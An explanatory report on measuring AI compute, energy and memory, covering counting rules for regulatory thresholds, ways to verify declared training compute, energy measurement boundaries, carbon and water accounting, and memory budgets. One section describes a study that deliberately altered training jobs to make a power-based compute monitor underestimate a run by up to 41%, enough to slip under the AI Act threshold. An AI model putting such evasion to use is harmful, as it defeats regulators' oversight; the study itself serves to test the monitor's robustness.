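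One objection to counting the compute used to train models that generate training data is that it is impractical. UltraFeedback, a public collection of rated answers that developers use to train models, contains outputs from 17 different models. Many are closed models whose owners have not disclosed their training compute, so a developer using the collection could not work out the total. Even if it could, Erben and colleagues see no reliable way to decide how much of each model's training had contributed to the new one. Casper and colleagues agree that counting is impractical for open resources, whose records are often inconsistent. They add that anyone can already use such resources without effort, so a regulator gains little by counting them.

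A broad rule also counts the same work more than once. If the developer in the example distils ten similar students from its teacher, each has a total of 2.0 × 10²⁵. Those totals add up to about 2 × 10²⁶, although the developer performed only 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. Double counting does no harm if each total is used only to indicate what one model can do, since each student learned from the teacher. It becomes a problem if a regulator adds the totals up or requires ten full assessments of nearly identical models. The Forum would limit the number of reports instead. When several variants of one model exceed a threshold, the developer would report only the best in a given period, such as six months.

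Counting rules can also influence research. Erben and colleagues warn that developers may avoid merging models if each merged model is assigned the combined total of its parts, even when it is only slightly better than those parts. They also point out that a company that generates synthetic data would face a higher total than one that bought similar data.

The argument for excluding safety work is more contested. Casper and colleagues fear that developers will do less of this work if it counts towards a threshold. They would let a developer exclude activities such as filtering illegal images from training data or teaching a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer showed in an auditable report that the work did not also make the model more capable.

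Erben and colleagues oppose exempting safety training because it often improves capability too, and the two effects are hard to separate. Their figures suggest, however, that counting safety training would rarely move a model across a threshold when pre-training dominates. They estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B, only part of which was for safety, took about 3.5 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 1% of its pre-training. Testing is easier to exempt because it leaves the weights unchanged, and the Commission already exempts it.

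The right threshold also depends on the counting rule. A regulator that switched from the Forum's count to the broadest one without changing its threshold would also cover student models like the one in the example.

Casper and colleagues would add a separate threshold for money spent, because developers can trade off money and computation. Paying people to write text, for example, costs more than generating it with a model but avoids a lot of computation. The price of outside services is also easy to audit, even when the compute behind them is unknown. Erben and colleagues see little benefit in a separate threshold, because there is no agreement on whether salaries and experiments belong in the cost of training, and regulators would have to keep adjusting the threshold as computing gets cheaper.

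### Checking a declared total

Regulators currently rely on the total that the developer reports. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed policy in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found no independent technical system for checking reported training compute in any of them.

The easiest check is to ask developers to explain how they calculated the total. A notification to the Commission must give the total to two significant figures and describe how the developer estimated it. Casper and colleagues would require a separate entry for each activity, from data preparation to testing. Each entry would state the activity's purpose, the calculation and the result, with reasons for any estimate or exemption. They acknowledge that such reports would burden developers and might expose sensitive information.

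*Thomson* (2026), a technical report on a family of language models, shows what an inspector can learn from a breakdown. It uses the Commission's hardware method, gives a utilisation figure for each stage of training, and notes that 32 additional chips scored answers during each reinforcement learning stage of the smaller model.

The developers reported 85% utilisation for continued pre-training, far above the usual 20% to 60%. They may have measured how much of the time the chips were busy instead of how close the chips came to their peak speed, which would make the operation count too high. For the first reinforcement learning stage, they reported 35%, plus or minus 16.5 percentage points. That uncertainty is nearly half the value and wider than the Commission's 30% margin, although the margin applies to the total and not to each stage. The developers also used utilisation figures from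 the smaller model to estimate compute for the larger one. An inspector who saw only the total would have no reason to question these figures.

An inspector can also compare an estimate based on parameters and data with one based on chips and time. Erben and colleagues would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence that something is wrong. Honest estimates can differ by a factor of two, so this check catches only large errors. It also can't detect false figures that agree with each other, because the developer supplies both estimates.

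**Chip-hours.** Cloud companies keep their own records of chip use for billing. For the example model, those records would show about 506,000 hours on H100 chips. In that time, the chips could have performed at most 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations with 16-bit numbers, or about 3.6 × 10²⁴ with 8-bit numbers. Both figures are well below the 10²⁵ threshold, so an inspector could confirm that this run stayed under it without learning anything else about the model.

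Such records give a maximum, which is less helpful when a run is close to a threshold. They also cover only one cloud company at a time and are weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group. About three quarters of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would often need help from other governments. Erben and colleagues suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their cloud companies for records to prove they have complied.

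Software can distinguish AI training from other work by analyzing power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Those tests took place under cooperative conditions, and nobody has systematically measured how well the classifiers perform when a customer tries to disguise its work.

Chips could eventually count operations themselves. Nvidia's H100 already has counters for this, but the company designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to become widespread.

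No instrument of this kind records what an operation was for. A chip does the same arithmetic for a discarded version as for the final model, so an inspector needs the developer's records to tell the two apart. The broadest accounting rule comes closest to what the hardware can measure. The Forum's and the Commission's rules both require an outsider to subtract work that only the developer can identify.

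### Estimating operations from power use

Data centres already meter their electricity, and a large training run draws high, steady power for weeks. Training the open language model BLOOM, for example, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day. Power readings can show that a large computing job is running, but a climate simulation may produce similar readings. Ansari found no published study of how often this method would misidentify other work as AI training.

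One researcher tested whether such readings could also show how many operations a run had used, without giving the inspector access to the developer's code. The hardware was a workstation with two linked V100 chips, an older Nvidia model. In its simplest form, the calculation was:

**operations ≈ (energy used − idle energy − fixed overhead) ÷ energy per operation**

The researcher trained small language models on random tokens in 88 configurations, ten times each. Software calculated the true number of operations from the sizes of the matrices that the chips multiplied. The researcher used two thirds of the configurations to set the values in the formula and the remaining third to test it, and repeated this with 200 random splits.

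Estimates based on power alone had a median error of 12.9%. Adding measurements of memory activity and traffic between the chips raised the error to 15.1%, which suggests that a basic power meter might be enough. A small neural network that used all the measurements reduced the error to 10.4%.

The researcher then tried to mislead the system by changing the training jobs. The most effective approach raised the median error to about 25%, and in the worst case the estimate was 41% too low. An error that large would make a run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ operations appear to have used 9.4 × 10²⁴, which is below the AI Act's threshold. The neural network was the most accurate on unaltered runs but also the easiest to mislead. The monitoring software also sometimes failed to recognise where a run began and ended.

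When no one tries to fool the monitor, its typical error is well within the Commission's 30% margin. But two old chips don't represent a cluster of tens of thousands well, because networks, cooling and hardware failures also affect a cluster's power use. The researcher tested only jobs that kept the chips busy at least 80% of the time. The researcher also designed both the monitor and the attacks, so a separate team might have found weaknesses that the researcher missed. The method has to be calibrated on known jobs, and the calibration values will differ for other chips.

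### Finding runs that nobody declared

These checks work only if the inspector knows about a run. Erben and colleagues treat undeclared runs as a separate problem, in which the first step is to find out who has enough chips. Regulators could require cloud companies to identify their largest customers, much as banks must identify their customers. Regulators could also keep a map of large clusters, using company announcements, chip sales and, as a last resort, satellite images.

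The United States tried a version of this in a 2023 executive order, which it revoked in January 2025. The order required companies to report clusters with a peak speed above 10²⁰ operations per second, equivalent to about 101,000 H100s at 16-bit precision. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in three days. A cluster of 10,000 H100s would be far below the reporting level but could still reach the EU's threshold in about a month. A map intended to support that threshold would have to include much smaller clusters than the order covered.

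Erben and colleagues would also use test scores as a clue, investigating further if a model performs far better than its declared compute would predict. A high score can't prove that a developer is hiding anything, because better data, better methods and distillation also raise scores. The student in the example might look suspicious even if its developer had followed the Commission's rules exactly, since the declared total would leave out the teacher's training.

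Employees may know about a run that no outside measurement would reveal. EU law already protects people who report breaches of the AI Act, and Erben and colleagues recommend secure channels for staff at AI developers and cloud companies to report false or missing declarations. Staff could also tell an inspector which operations belonged to the final model, which can't be determined from chip-hours and power readings.

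## Measuring energy from the chip to the data centre

Power, in watts, is the rate at which a machine uses energy. A machine that draws 700 watts for an hour uses 700 watt-hours (Wh), and a million watt-hours make a megawatt-hour (MWh). Anyone measuring an AI model's energy use has to decide which equipment to include. This measurement boundary may cover only the chips, or it may extend to the servers around them, to the spare servers a company keeps ready, or to the whole building. Each wider boundary gives a larger figure for the same work.

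### Four boundaries

Nvidia's chips have built-in power sensors, which software reads through a library called NVML. NVML gives the average power over the past second and, on data-centre chips, a running total of energy. A program can find a job's energy use by subtracting the total before the job from the total after it. According to *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026), the running total is preferable because a one-second average is too slow to capture short bursts of work. Most workstation and consumer cards don't have a running total, according to *Minibatch persistency, eight years later* (2026), so researchers who use them have to add up power readings instead.

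Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, tested more than 70 Nvidia chips and compared some of the chips' power readings with those from an external meter. The readings were accurate to about 5%, or 35 watts for a chip drawing 700 watts, rather than the 5 watts stated in Nvidia's documentation. The researchers also found that the sensors on A100 and H100 chips sampled power for only a quarter of the running time. When they ran the same short program repeatedly on an A100, the readings ranged from 80 to 200 watts.

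These gaps matter less in a long, steady training run, where the power changes little between samples. Short jobs need to be repeated. In *Understanding the Energy Scaling of Large Language Model Inference Across Context Lengths*, Chkir, Danish and colleagues (2026) had an A100 generate at least 200 tokens per measurement. This took about two seconds, long enough for the energy counter to update several times. They ran each test ten times.

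A standard H100 server holds eight H100 chips along with ordinary processors, memory, fans and power supplies. Intel processors have built-in energy counters, called RAPL, which are usually accurate to within 2 watts, according to *Calibrating Microgrid Simulations for Energy-Aware Computing Systems* (2026). In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026) found no similar accuracy tests for AMD processors, which their H100 servers use.

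The server's management system or the power strip in its rack can measure the whole machine, including fans and losses in the power supply, but these readings are less frequent than the chip's own. *TokenPowerBench* (Niu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports tests in which the AI chips typically accounted for over 60% of the energy, so a chip-only figure can miss more than a third of what a server uses.

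External meters are more accurate, but *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) points out that they are hard to install across a large cluster. The manufacturer's power rating is easier to find but usually higher than the actual draw. Vercellino and colleagues cite tests in which an H100 server rated at 10.2 kilowatts peaked at 8.4.

Companies keep spare servers running to handle sudden demand or replace machines that fail. A company measures the energy these servers use for a model by combining power readings with its records of which servers it assigned to the model and how long they stood idle. A meter can't show which product an idle server supports, so the result depends on those records. Outsiders can't check how the company divided the energy, so the error is unknown.

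A data centre's cooling equipment, transformers and backup batteries also use electricity. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the building's total energy divided by the energy its computing equipment uses. Operators calculate it from meters at the grid connection and at the computing equipment. Vahdat and Dean's *How much energy does Google's AI use?* (2025) gives an average PUE of 1.09 for Google's data centres, which means cooling and power losses add 9% to the energy the computing equipment uses.

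The largest errors come from using another building's PUE. Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard* assumes a US average of 1.45, which would overstate the energy used by a job in an average Google data centre by a third. PUE also doesn't measure waste inside the computing equipment. A building full of idle servers can have an excellent PUE, because the energy those servers use counts as computing energy.

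### Measurement and software estimates

Many researchers have no external meter and rely on software. The simplest tools, such as the ML Emissions Calculator, multiply running time by a fixed power figure for that type of chip. Others, such as CodeCarbon, read the sensors on the chip and processor while the program runs.

*Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) compared a fixed estimate of 300 watts and estimates from CodeCarbon with readings from a cheap energy meter plugged in at the wall. The models tested were 30 image classifiers and 20 language models, run on a workstation with a single graphics card. Both approaches were wrong by up to 40%. The fixed estimate was too high for small models and too low for large ones, one of which drew 534 watts. CodeCarbon's estimates rose and fell with the meter readings but were always too low.

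Much of CodeCarbon's error probably comes from fans and power supply losses, which the wall meter includes but the processor sensors miss. Someone who had measured a machine once at the wall could correct for this part of the error. The 40% figure may not apply to large servers, where the AI chips account for a different share of the total energy use.

Outsiders can't read the sensors for a closed model that runs only in its developer's data centres. In September 2026, Sustainable AI Group introduced CLEER, a method for estimating the energy use of these models. The group measured open models in more than 2,400 test runs. CLEER matches each closed model to open ones with similar observed performance, then adds estimates for the host servers, idle capacity and cooling. The matching is the weak point, because two models that perform alike may run on different chips or handle different numbers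 of requests at once.

*TokWatt* (2026), a database of published energy figures, adjusts them to a common measurement boundary but can't correct for how busy the chips were or how many requests they handled together. Of its 19 reference values, 12 depend on a single source. Among the companies it covers, only Google, OpenAI and Mistral have published figures per query, and Mistral's are for carbon and water instead of energy. OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh for an average ChatGPT query comes from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman, that does not explain how the company measured it.

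### Google's figure for one prompt

Google published its method in August 2025. Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, first listed every model behind the Gemini app, including small ones that sort and rank requests. They then identified the servers running each model, read the power at those servers' power supplies, and recorded how long each machine was active or idle. Finally, they added the data centre's overhead and divided by the number of prompts:

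**energy per prompt = (server power × time × PUE) ÷ number of prompts**

The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh:

| Part | Energy (Wh) | Running total (Wh) |
|---|---|---|
| Active AI chips | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Idle reserve machines | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Cooling and power losses | 0.02 | 0.24 |

For comparison, Elsworth and colleagues also used the approach of many earlier studies and got 0.10 Wh. This figure counts only active AI chips in the most efficient tenth of the data centres. Including the whole fleet raises it to 0.14 Wh, and adding the other equipment raises it to 0.24 Wh, so the choice of equipment to count explains only part of the gap.

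Results from other studies can differ even more. Elsworth and colleagues note that two sets of measurements for Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B differ by a factor of six. One benchmark in their comparison runs a single request at a time, which makes models easier to compare but uses far more energy per request than a busy commercial service does.

Mytton's generally favourable review, *The environmental impact of Google Gemini AI text prompts*, notes that even the full boundary leaves out training, data storage, users' devices and outside networks. The boundary covers the Gemini app but not the AI answers in Google Search, and it is unclear whether it includes data centres that other companies run for Google. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) adds that it excludes requests for images and video. According to Vahdat and Dean, no outside party had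 verified the data.

Critics also object to the use of a median. According to Windows Central, Shaolei Ren, a researcher whose earlier estimates of AI's water use the study cites, complained that Google gave too little detail about its median prompt. The study does explain that Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models from lowest to highest, and went up the list until it had covered half of all prompts. The published "median" is the average for the model at that point. The study doesn't give the length of a typical prompt or answer, although longer answers take more energy.

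Suppose three models serve an app. One handles 30% of prompts at 0.1 Wh each, another handles 40% at 0.24 Wh, and a large reasoning model handles the remaining 30% at 2 Wh. Google's method gives a median of 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 0.73 Wh. If the reasoning model used twice as much energy per prompt, the median would stay the same.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few unusually high-energy prompts can distort the mean. The median is reasonable for describing a typical request, but calculating the app's total energy requires multiplying the mean by the number of prompts. Mytton suggests also publishing percentiles and per-token figures.

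The method also affects comparisons over time. Google reports that energy per median prompt fell 33-fold in a year, mostly because of improvements to the models. If a company moves most users to a smaller model, its median can fall sharply even if no existing model has become more efficient. A typical prompt does then use less energy, but the figure doesn't measure how much each model improved.

### From chip-hours to training energy

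Training is easier to measure than use in one respect, because the developer knows which chips worked on the model. The example model needs about 506,000 H100-hours for pre-training at 40% utilisation. An H100 has a maximum power of 700 watts, which gives:

506,000 hours × 700 W ≈ 354 MWh

The assumptions behind this figure err in different directions.

Assuming that chips always draw their maximum power makes the energy estimate too high. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) reports that H100s averaged 620 to 649 watts while pre-training Olmo 3, a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI. At that power, the example model's chips would use 314 to 328 MWh.

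The estimate of chip-hours assumes 40% utilisation, which could be too high or too low. At 30%, the run would use 472 MWh at maximum power. Pre-training the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model on 6 trillion tokens took 234,475 H100-hours, which implies a utilisation of about 30%.

Leaving out host machines and cooling makes the estimate too low. For Olmo 3, Morrison and colleagues multiplied chip energy by 1.74 to cover the rest of the computing equipment, then by a power usage effectiveness (PUE) of 1.2 to cover cooling and other data-centre overhead. Together these factors roughly double the chip energy. The example model would then need about 740 MWh at maximum chip power, or 655 to 686 MWh at the power Morrison and colleagues measured.

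The factor of 1.74 comes from Epoch AI, not from measurements of the Olmo servers. It may be somewhat high, because the 8.4-kilowatt server peak that Vercellino and colleagues cite is only 1.5 times the combined rating of eight H100s, but the factor also covers equipment outside the server.

The 655 to 686 MWh estimate can be checked against the smaller Olmo 3 model, whose pre-training took about 2.5 × 10²³ operations and an estimated 304 MWh of data-centre energy. At the same rate, the example model would take about 870 MWh. This figure is higher mostly because Olmo's utilisation was lower. A realistic range is therefore about 650 to 870 MWh, or roughly twice the simple estimate. A 5% error in the chip sensors is small by comparison.

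Rated power is a much worse guide to some later stages of training. The average chip power below follows from the hours and energy that Morrison and colleagues report for the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 reasoning model:

| Stage | H100-hours | Data-centre energy (MWh) | Average chip power (W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,050,287 | 1,423 | 649 |
| Training on long texts | 23,497 | 27 | 541 |
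| Reinforcement learning: generating answers | 68,500 | 86 | 600 |
| Reinforcement learning: updating weights | 27,400 | 12 | 212 |

The chips that updated the weights spent about three quarters of their time waiting for other chips to finish generating answers. Assuming that each one drew 700 watts the whole time would overstate their energy use more than threefold.

A chip's power draw varies even during pre-training. In *Holistically Evaluating the Environmental Impact of Creating Language Models*, Morrison, Na and colleagues (2025) found that an H100's power fell from over 600 watts to about 100 whenever the system paused to save a copy of the model. They measured one server during each run and multiplied the result by the number of servers, so any differences between servers could make the total inaccurate.

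### Counting the experiments as well

The final run may account for only part of the energy a developer uses. The 2025 study estimated that the final runs of the Allen Institute's earlier models used 913 MWh, and that development, including failed runs and tests of different settings, used another 459 MWh, about a third of the total.

For Olmo 3, the total was about 12,300 MWh, of which the final runs used 1,947 MWh, or 16%. The study's other figures imply about 8,300 MWh for development and 2,000 MWh for generating synthetic training data. Excluding data generation, development accounted for 82% of chip-hours and 81% of chip energy.

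The 2026 study compares this with a development share of "approximately 50%" of total compute in the earlier work. But in that work, development used about half as much energy as the final runs, or about a third of the total. The rise to about four fifths is therefore larger than the study describes.

Morrison and colleagues attribute the growth to the number of training stages, each of which needs its own experiments. Development took 68.5% of the chip-hours for pre-training and over 91% for every later stage. They also cite an estimate by Denain and Wu of Epoch AI, based on financial disclosures, that final runs made up 10% to 23% of research computing costs at three large AI companies. The chip-hour figures and the spending estimate both suggest that counting only the final run leaves out most of the computing needed to produce a new model.

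The two studies drew different boundaries around the energy they counted, which can mislead anyone comparing the models. The 2025 study counted only chip energy and PUE. It put training the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 at 157 MWh for 4 trillion tokens, or 39 MWh per trillion. Pre-training the Olmo 3 model of the same size took 51 MWh per trillion, 29% more than that unadjusted figure. Applying the 1.74 factor to OLMo 2 as well raises its figure to 68 MWh per trillion, so on the same boundary Olmo 3 used about a quarter less.

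### Carbon and water

People often convert energy into carbon emissions or water use, which are closer to the environmental harm they care about. The basic calculations are simple:

**carbon = data-centre energy × emissions per kilowatt-hour**

**water = data-centre energy × litres per kilowatt-hour**

Both conversion factors depend on where the data centre is. If the example model's pre-training takes 740 MWh, it would emit about 245 tonnes of carbon dioxide using the electricity supply in Austin, Texas, whose emissions Morrison and colleagues put at 332 grams per kilowatt-hour. It would emit about 470 tonnes using gas generators beside the data centre, which is the default in the CLEER dashboard.

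Carbon emissions can be a poor guide to a model's efficiency. In a table in the 2025 study, one version of OLMo 7B used 149 MWh on a supercomputer that runs on hydroelectric power, and the study counts its emissions as zero. Its twin used 114 MWh elsewhere but emitted 70 tonnes, so a ranking by carbon would put the version that used more energy first.

Emissions estimates also depend on the accounting method. Location-based accounting uses the emissions of the local grid. Market-based accounting credits a company for the clean energy it buys, even if that energy comes from somewhere else. Google's average emissions for 2024 were 345 grams per kilowatt-hour by location and 94 by market. Elsworth and colleagues used the market-based figure, which gives 0.03 grams per median prompt, including a share of the emissions from making the hardware. The location-based figure would give about 0.09 grams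 for the same electricity.

Ren and another researcher, Alex de Vries-Gao, argue that Google should have used location-based figures, according to Windows Central. Mytton considers the market-based method justified for a worldwide fleet but would like to see both kinds of figures. Market-based figures are useful for judging a company's energy purchases but misleading for comparing models, because a developer can lower them by buying clean energy without changing the model.

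Data centres may evaporate water to cool their equipment, and many power plants evaporate water to generate electricity. Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres per prompt, about five drops, covers only the water used at its data centres, not at power plants. PC Gamer reported that Ren had told The Verge Google was "hiding the critical information". More than a year later, *Today I learned a single Google Gemini query uses about five drops* (Mukherjee, 2026) criticised the same omission.

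The Olmo 3 study, by contrast, counts 1.29 litres of water per kilowatt-hour at power plants but none on site, because its Texas data centre recirculates its cooling water. Its water figure therefore has no component in common with Google's.

If the electricity for Google's median prompt used as much water per kilowatt-hour as the Texas supply, the prompt's total water use would rise from 0.26 to about 0.57 millilitres. At the 3.10 litres per kilowatt-hour that the 2025 study assumes for a data centre in Iowa, the total would be about 1 millilitre. Mistral reports 45 millilitres for a typical answer from its assistant, over 170 times Google's original 0.26. The two companies' figures have different measurement boundaries and locations, so nobody can tell how much of the gap comes from the models.

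Even careful studies can use the wrong location's factors to convert energy into carbon and water figures. Morrison and colleagues generated Olmo 3's synthetic data on Frontier, a supercomputer in Tennessee, but their carbon and water totals for that work match the factors for Texas. It is better to compare models by energy use measured within the same boundary, and to use one set of conversion factors if carbon or water figures are also needed.

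## Measuring memory

An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The example model's weights take up 16 GB in 16-bit form. Training the same model takes about 128 GB before the chips process any text, because the training program stores several other numbers for every weight.

### What training keeps in memory

The usual estimate comes from *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019). It assumes mixed-precision training, in which chips do most of the arithmetic with 16-bit numbers but keep a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small adjustments aren't lost to rounding. It also assumes that the developer uses Adam, a popular optimiser (the part of the training program that decides how much to change each weight). Optimisers work from gradients, which the backward pass computes to measure how each weight affects the error. For every weight, Adam stores two running averages, one of its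 gradients and one of their squares.

| Item | Bytes per parameter | Example model (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 16 |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 16 |
| Copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 32 |
| Average gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 32 |
| Average squared gradients, 32-bit | 4 | 32 |
| **Total** | **16** | **128** |

The three 32-bit items make up the optimiser state, which accounts for three quarters of the total.

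*Placement Semantics for Distributed Deep Learning* (2026) still uses 16 bytes per parameter, but calls it a convention. Other number formats give different totals. In *Dominant-Layer ZO* (2026), fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3-8B, which is about the same size as the example model, used at most 68 GB of memory. The optimiser state took 33 GB, or 4 bytes per parameter instead of 12.

The activations saved from the forward pass come on top of this, and their size depends on how much text the chips process at once. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, derived an approximate formula for models like GPT-3:

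**activation memory ≈ L × s × b × h × (34 + 5 × a × s ÷ h) bytes**

L is the number of layers, s the number of tokens in each text, b the number of texts and h the model's width. The number of attention heads in each layer, which compare tokens separately and in parallel, is a. The result is only a rough guide for newer models, whose layers are slightly different. With 32 layers, 32 heads, a width of 4,096 and a single text of 8,192 tokens, the example model's activations would fill about 380 GB. Nine tenths of that comes from the second term in the brackets, which covers the tables that attention produces when it compares every token with every other.

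These formulas give a minimum. Training programs also need temporary working space, and free memory can end up in pieces too small to use. Rajbhandari and colleagues saw jobs run out of memory with more than 30% of it still free.

### Trading memory for operations or communication

Recomputation reduces the memory needed to store activations. If the developer recalculates all of them, the program stores only the input to each layer. For the example model, those inputs take 2.1 GB, and the layer being recalculated needs up to 12 GB of working space. Korthikanti and colleagues found that full recomputation made training 30% to 40% slower, in line with the one-third increase in operations.

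An alternative is to discard only the attention tables, which take up a lot of space but need little arithmetic to rebuild. This would reduce the example model's activations to about 37 GB. For GPT-3, it cut activation memory by 70% and increased the number of operations by only 2.7%.

The weights, gradients and optimiser state need a different solution. When several chips train a model together, the simplest arrangement gives each chip a full copy and a different share of the data. Eight chips would then need 1,024 GB between them to hold eight copies of the same 128 GB, and no H100 could hold even one copy. Sharding divides the copy among the chips instead. Rajbhandari and colleagues do this in stages, shown here for the example model on eight chips:

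| What the chips divide | Memory per chip (GB) | Data each chip sends per training step (GB) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 128 | 28 |
| Optimiser state | 44 | 28 |
| Optimiser state and gradients | 30 | 28 |
| Optimiser state, gradients and weights | 16 | 42 |

The chips have to exchange gradients anyway, so the first two stages of sharding add no traffic. Dividing the weights increases traffic by 50%, because each chip must repeatedly fetch the parts it doesn't hold, but memory per chip then keeps falling as the developer adds chips, reaching 2 GB with 64 chips. Sharding therefore lets a developer train on chips with little memory if the links between them are fast.

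### Weights and cache when a model runs

Inference needs no gradients or optimiser state, so the weights are the largest fixed use of memory. Quantisation shrinks them by storing each weight in fewer bits. The example model takes 16 GB at 16 bits, 8 GB at 8 bits and about 4 GB at 4 bits. *FinLoRA* (2024) lists almost the same sizes for Llama 3 8B, with 16.06 GB at 16 bits and 4.02 GB at 4 bits.

Four bits can represent only 16 values. The program divides the weights into small blocks, scales each block by its largest weight, and rounds every weight to the nearest available value. It also stores the scales. One 32-bit scale for every 64 weights adds half a bit per weight, or 0.5 GB for the example model. *QLoRA* (Dettmers, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2023) reduced this overhead by three quarters by quantising the scales too. Its 4-bit version of a 7-billion-parameter model still took 5 GB, more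 than the 3.5 GB that the parameter count suggests, so 4 GB for the example model is a lower bound.

The other large item is the KV cache. When a model generates a token, attention compares it with all the earlier ones. Each layer represents an earlier token by a key, which determines how relevant that token is, and a value, which carries the information to pass on. Storing the keys and values saves the computer from recalculating them for every new token. The cache takes:

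**2 × layers × KV heads × head dimension × bytes per number × tokens**

The 2 covers keys and values. KV heads are the sets of keys and values that a layer stores, and the head dimension is how many numbers each key or value contains. Suppose the example model has 8 KV heads of dimension 128 in each of its 32 layers, and stores each number in 2 bytes:

2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes per token

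The cache takes up about 131 kilobytes per token, the same figure *KV-LTM* (2026) uses for an 8-billion-parameter model with this design. At 128,000 tokens, the cache reaches 16.8 GB, slightly more than the model's weights.

Every conversation needs its own cache, although conversations that begin with the same text can share the cache for that text. Singh (2026), in *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall*, calculates that an 80 GB H100 has room for about 488,000 tokens after loading the 16-bit weights of Llama 3 8B. That is enough for three conversations of 128,000 tokens or 61 of 8,000. *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026) estimates that a model with 70 billion parameters needs over a terabyte of cache to handle a hundred simultaneous requests of about 32,000 tokens each. The hospital in the earlier example, with 4 GB left on its 20 GB machine, could process documents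 of up to about 30,000 tokens, or about 120,000 if it used 4-bit weights.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to cache size. In the example model, 32 attention heads share 8 KV heads. If each had its own, the cache would be four times as large. According to *Predictive Multi-Tier Memory Management for KV Cache in Large-Scale GPU Inference* (2026), mistakenly using the number of attention heads in the formula would overstate the cache eightfold for Llama 3 70B and 57-fold for DeepSeek-V3, which stores compressed keys and values. Some newer models keep a growing cache in only a fraction of their layers. Qwen3.6-27B does so in 16 of its 64 layers, according to *Minima-KV* (2026). It needs half as much cache per token as the example model despite having over three times as many parameters.

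Software also affects how much memory a model needs. Singh cites measurements in which programs that reserved space for each conversation in advance wasted 60% to 80% of their cache memory, while programs that assigned it in small blocks wasted under 4%. Storing the cache at 8 bits instead of 16 halves its size. Below 4 bits, simple quantisation methods quickly make the model's output worse.

### Updating a model with less memory

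Updating all the example model's weights takes as much memory as training it from scratch (128 GB plus activations), even if the update uses very little data. Adapters avoid most of this memory use. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the developer freezes the original weights and adds a pair of small matrices beside some or all of the large ones. Training changes only the small matrices, so only they need gradients and optimiser state.

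*LoRA* (2021) reported that its method reduced the memory needed for updating GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, from 1.2 TB to 350 GB. The 350 GB is equal to 2 bytes per parameter, the size of the frozen weights alone. The file that stores the result of the update shrank from 350 GB to 35 MB.

When the adapter is this small, the frozen weights take up most of the memory, so Dettmers and colleagues quantised them to 4 bits and trained 16-bit adapters on top, a method they called QLoRA. This reduced the memory needed to fine-tune a 65-billion-parameter model from over 780 GB to under 48 GB, which fits on a single professional graphics card. The adapter for their 7-billion-parameter model took up only 26 MB.

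For Llama 3 8B, *FinLoRA* reports that adapter training used 30.9 GB of memory with 16-bit frozen weights, 11.4 GB with 8-bit weights and 8.3 GB with 4-bit weights. Going from 16 to 8 bits reduced memory use by 19.5 GB, but the weights shrank by only 8 GB, so other settings probably changed too.

Islam (2026) makes a more controlled comparison in *AQLoRA*. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B took up to 20.5 GB of memory with LoRA and 10.8 GB with QLoRA. QLoRA is slower, though, because the chip has to convert the 4-bit weights back to 16 bits whenever it uses them. Islam cites studies in which QLoRA ran at 70% to 80% of LoRA's speed. Keeping a fifth of the layers at 16 bits made training about 5% faster than QLoRA on average, with similar accuracy, but took about 0.5 GB more memory on the 7-billion-parameter model.

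Sources disagree about how much adapters reduce quality. Dettmers and colleagues found that QLoRA matched full fine-tuning in their tests. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a figure of 93% to 96% of full fine-tuning's quality and recommends full fine-tuning for tasks that require a deep change in the model's knowledge. Those percentages are a rule of thumb, and the loss probably depends on the task. Adapters save far less arithmetic than memory, since every token still passes through the frozen weights.

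### Peak memory, average memory and bandwidth

Peak memory determines whether a job can run. A job that needs 81 GB, even for a fraction of a second, will normally fail on an 80 GB chip. The peak may come at an unexpected point, such as when the model is loaded. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a 30-billion-parameter model that occupies about 18 GB in 4-bit form but temporarily needs about 80 GB of the host computer's memory and disk space during loading, because the program starts from the 16-bit weights.

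PyTorch, a widely used software library for AI, records peak memory automatically. Its function *torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated* returns the most memory that the program's data has occupied since the program started. A developer who wants the peak for a single training step has to reset the counter first. A second function, *torch.cuda.memory.max_memory_reserved*, also counts the spare memory that PyTorch holds for later use. The first function can return far less than the total memory in use on the chip. In the forum thread *PyTorch's torch.cuda.max_memory_allocated() showing different results from nvidia-smi?*, one user got 13.5 GB from it while seeing about 32 GB in use. A published memory figure is therefore hard to interpret without the name of the tool that produced it.

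A developer finds average memory use by measuring current use at regular intervals. The average helps a company decide how to share machines between jobs, but a job with a low average may still not fit on a smaller chip.

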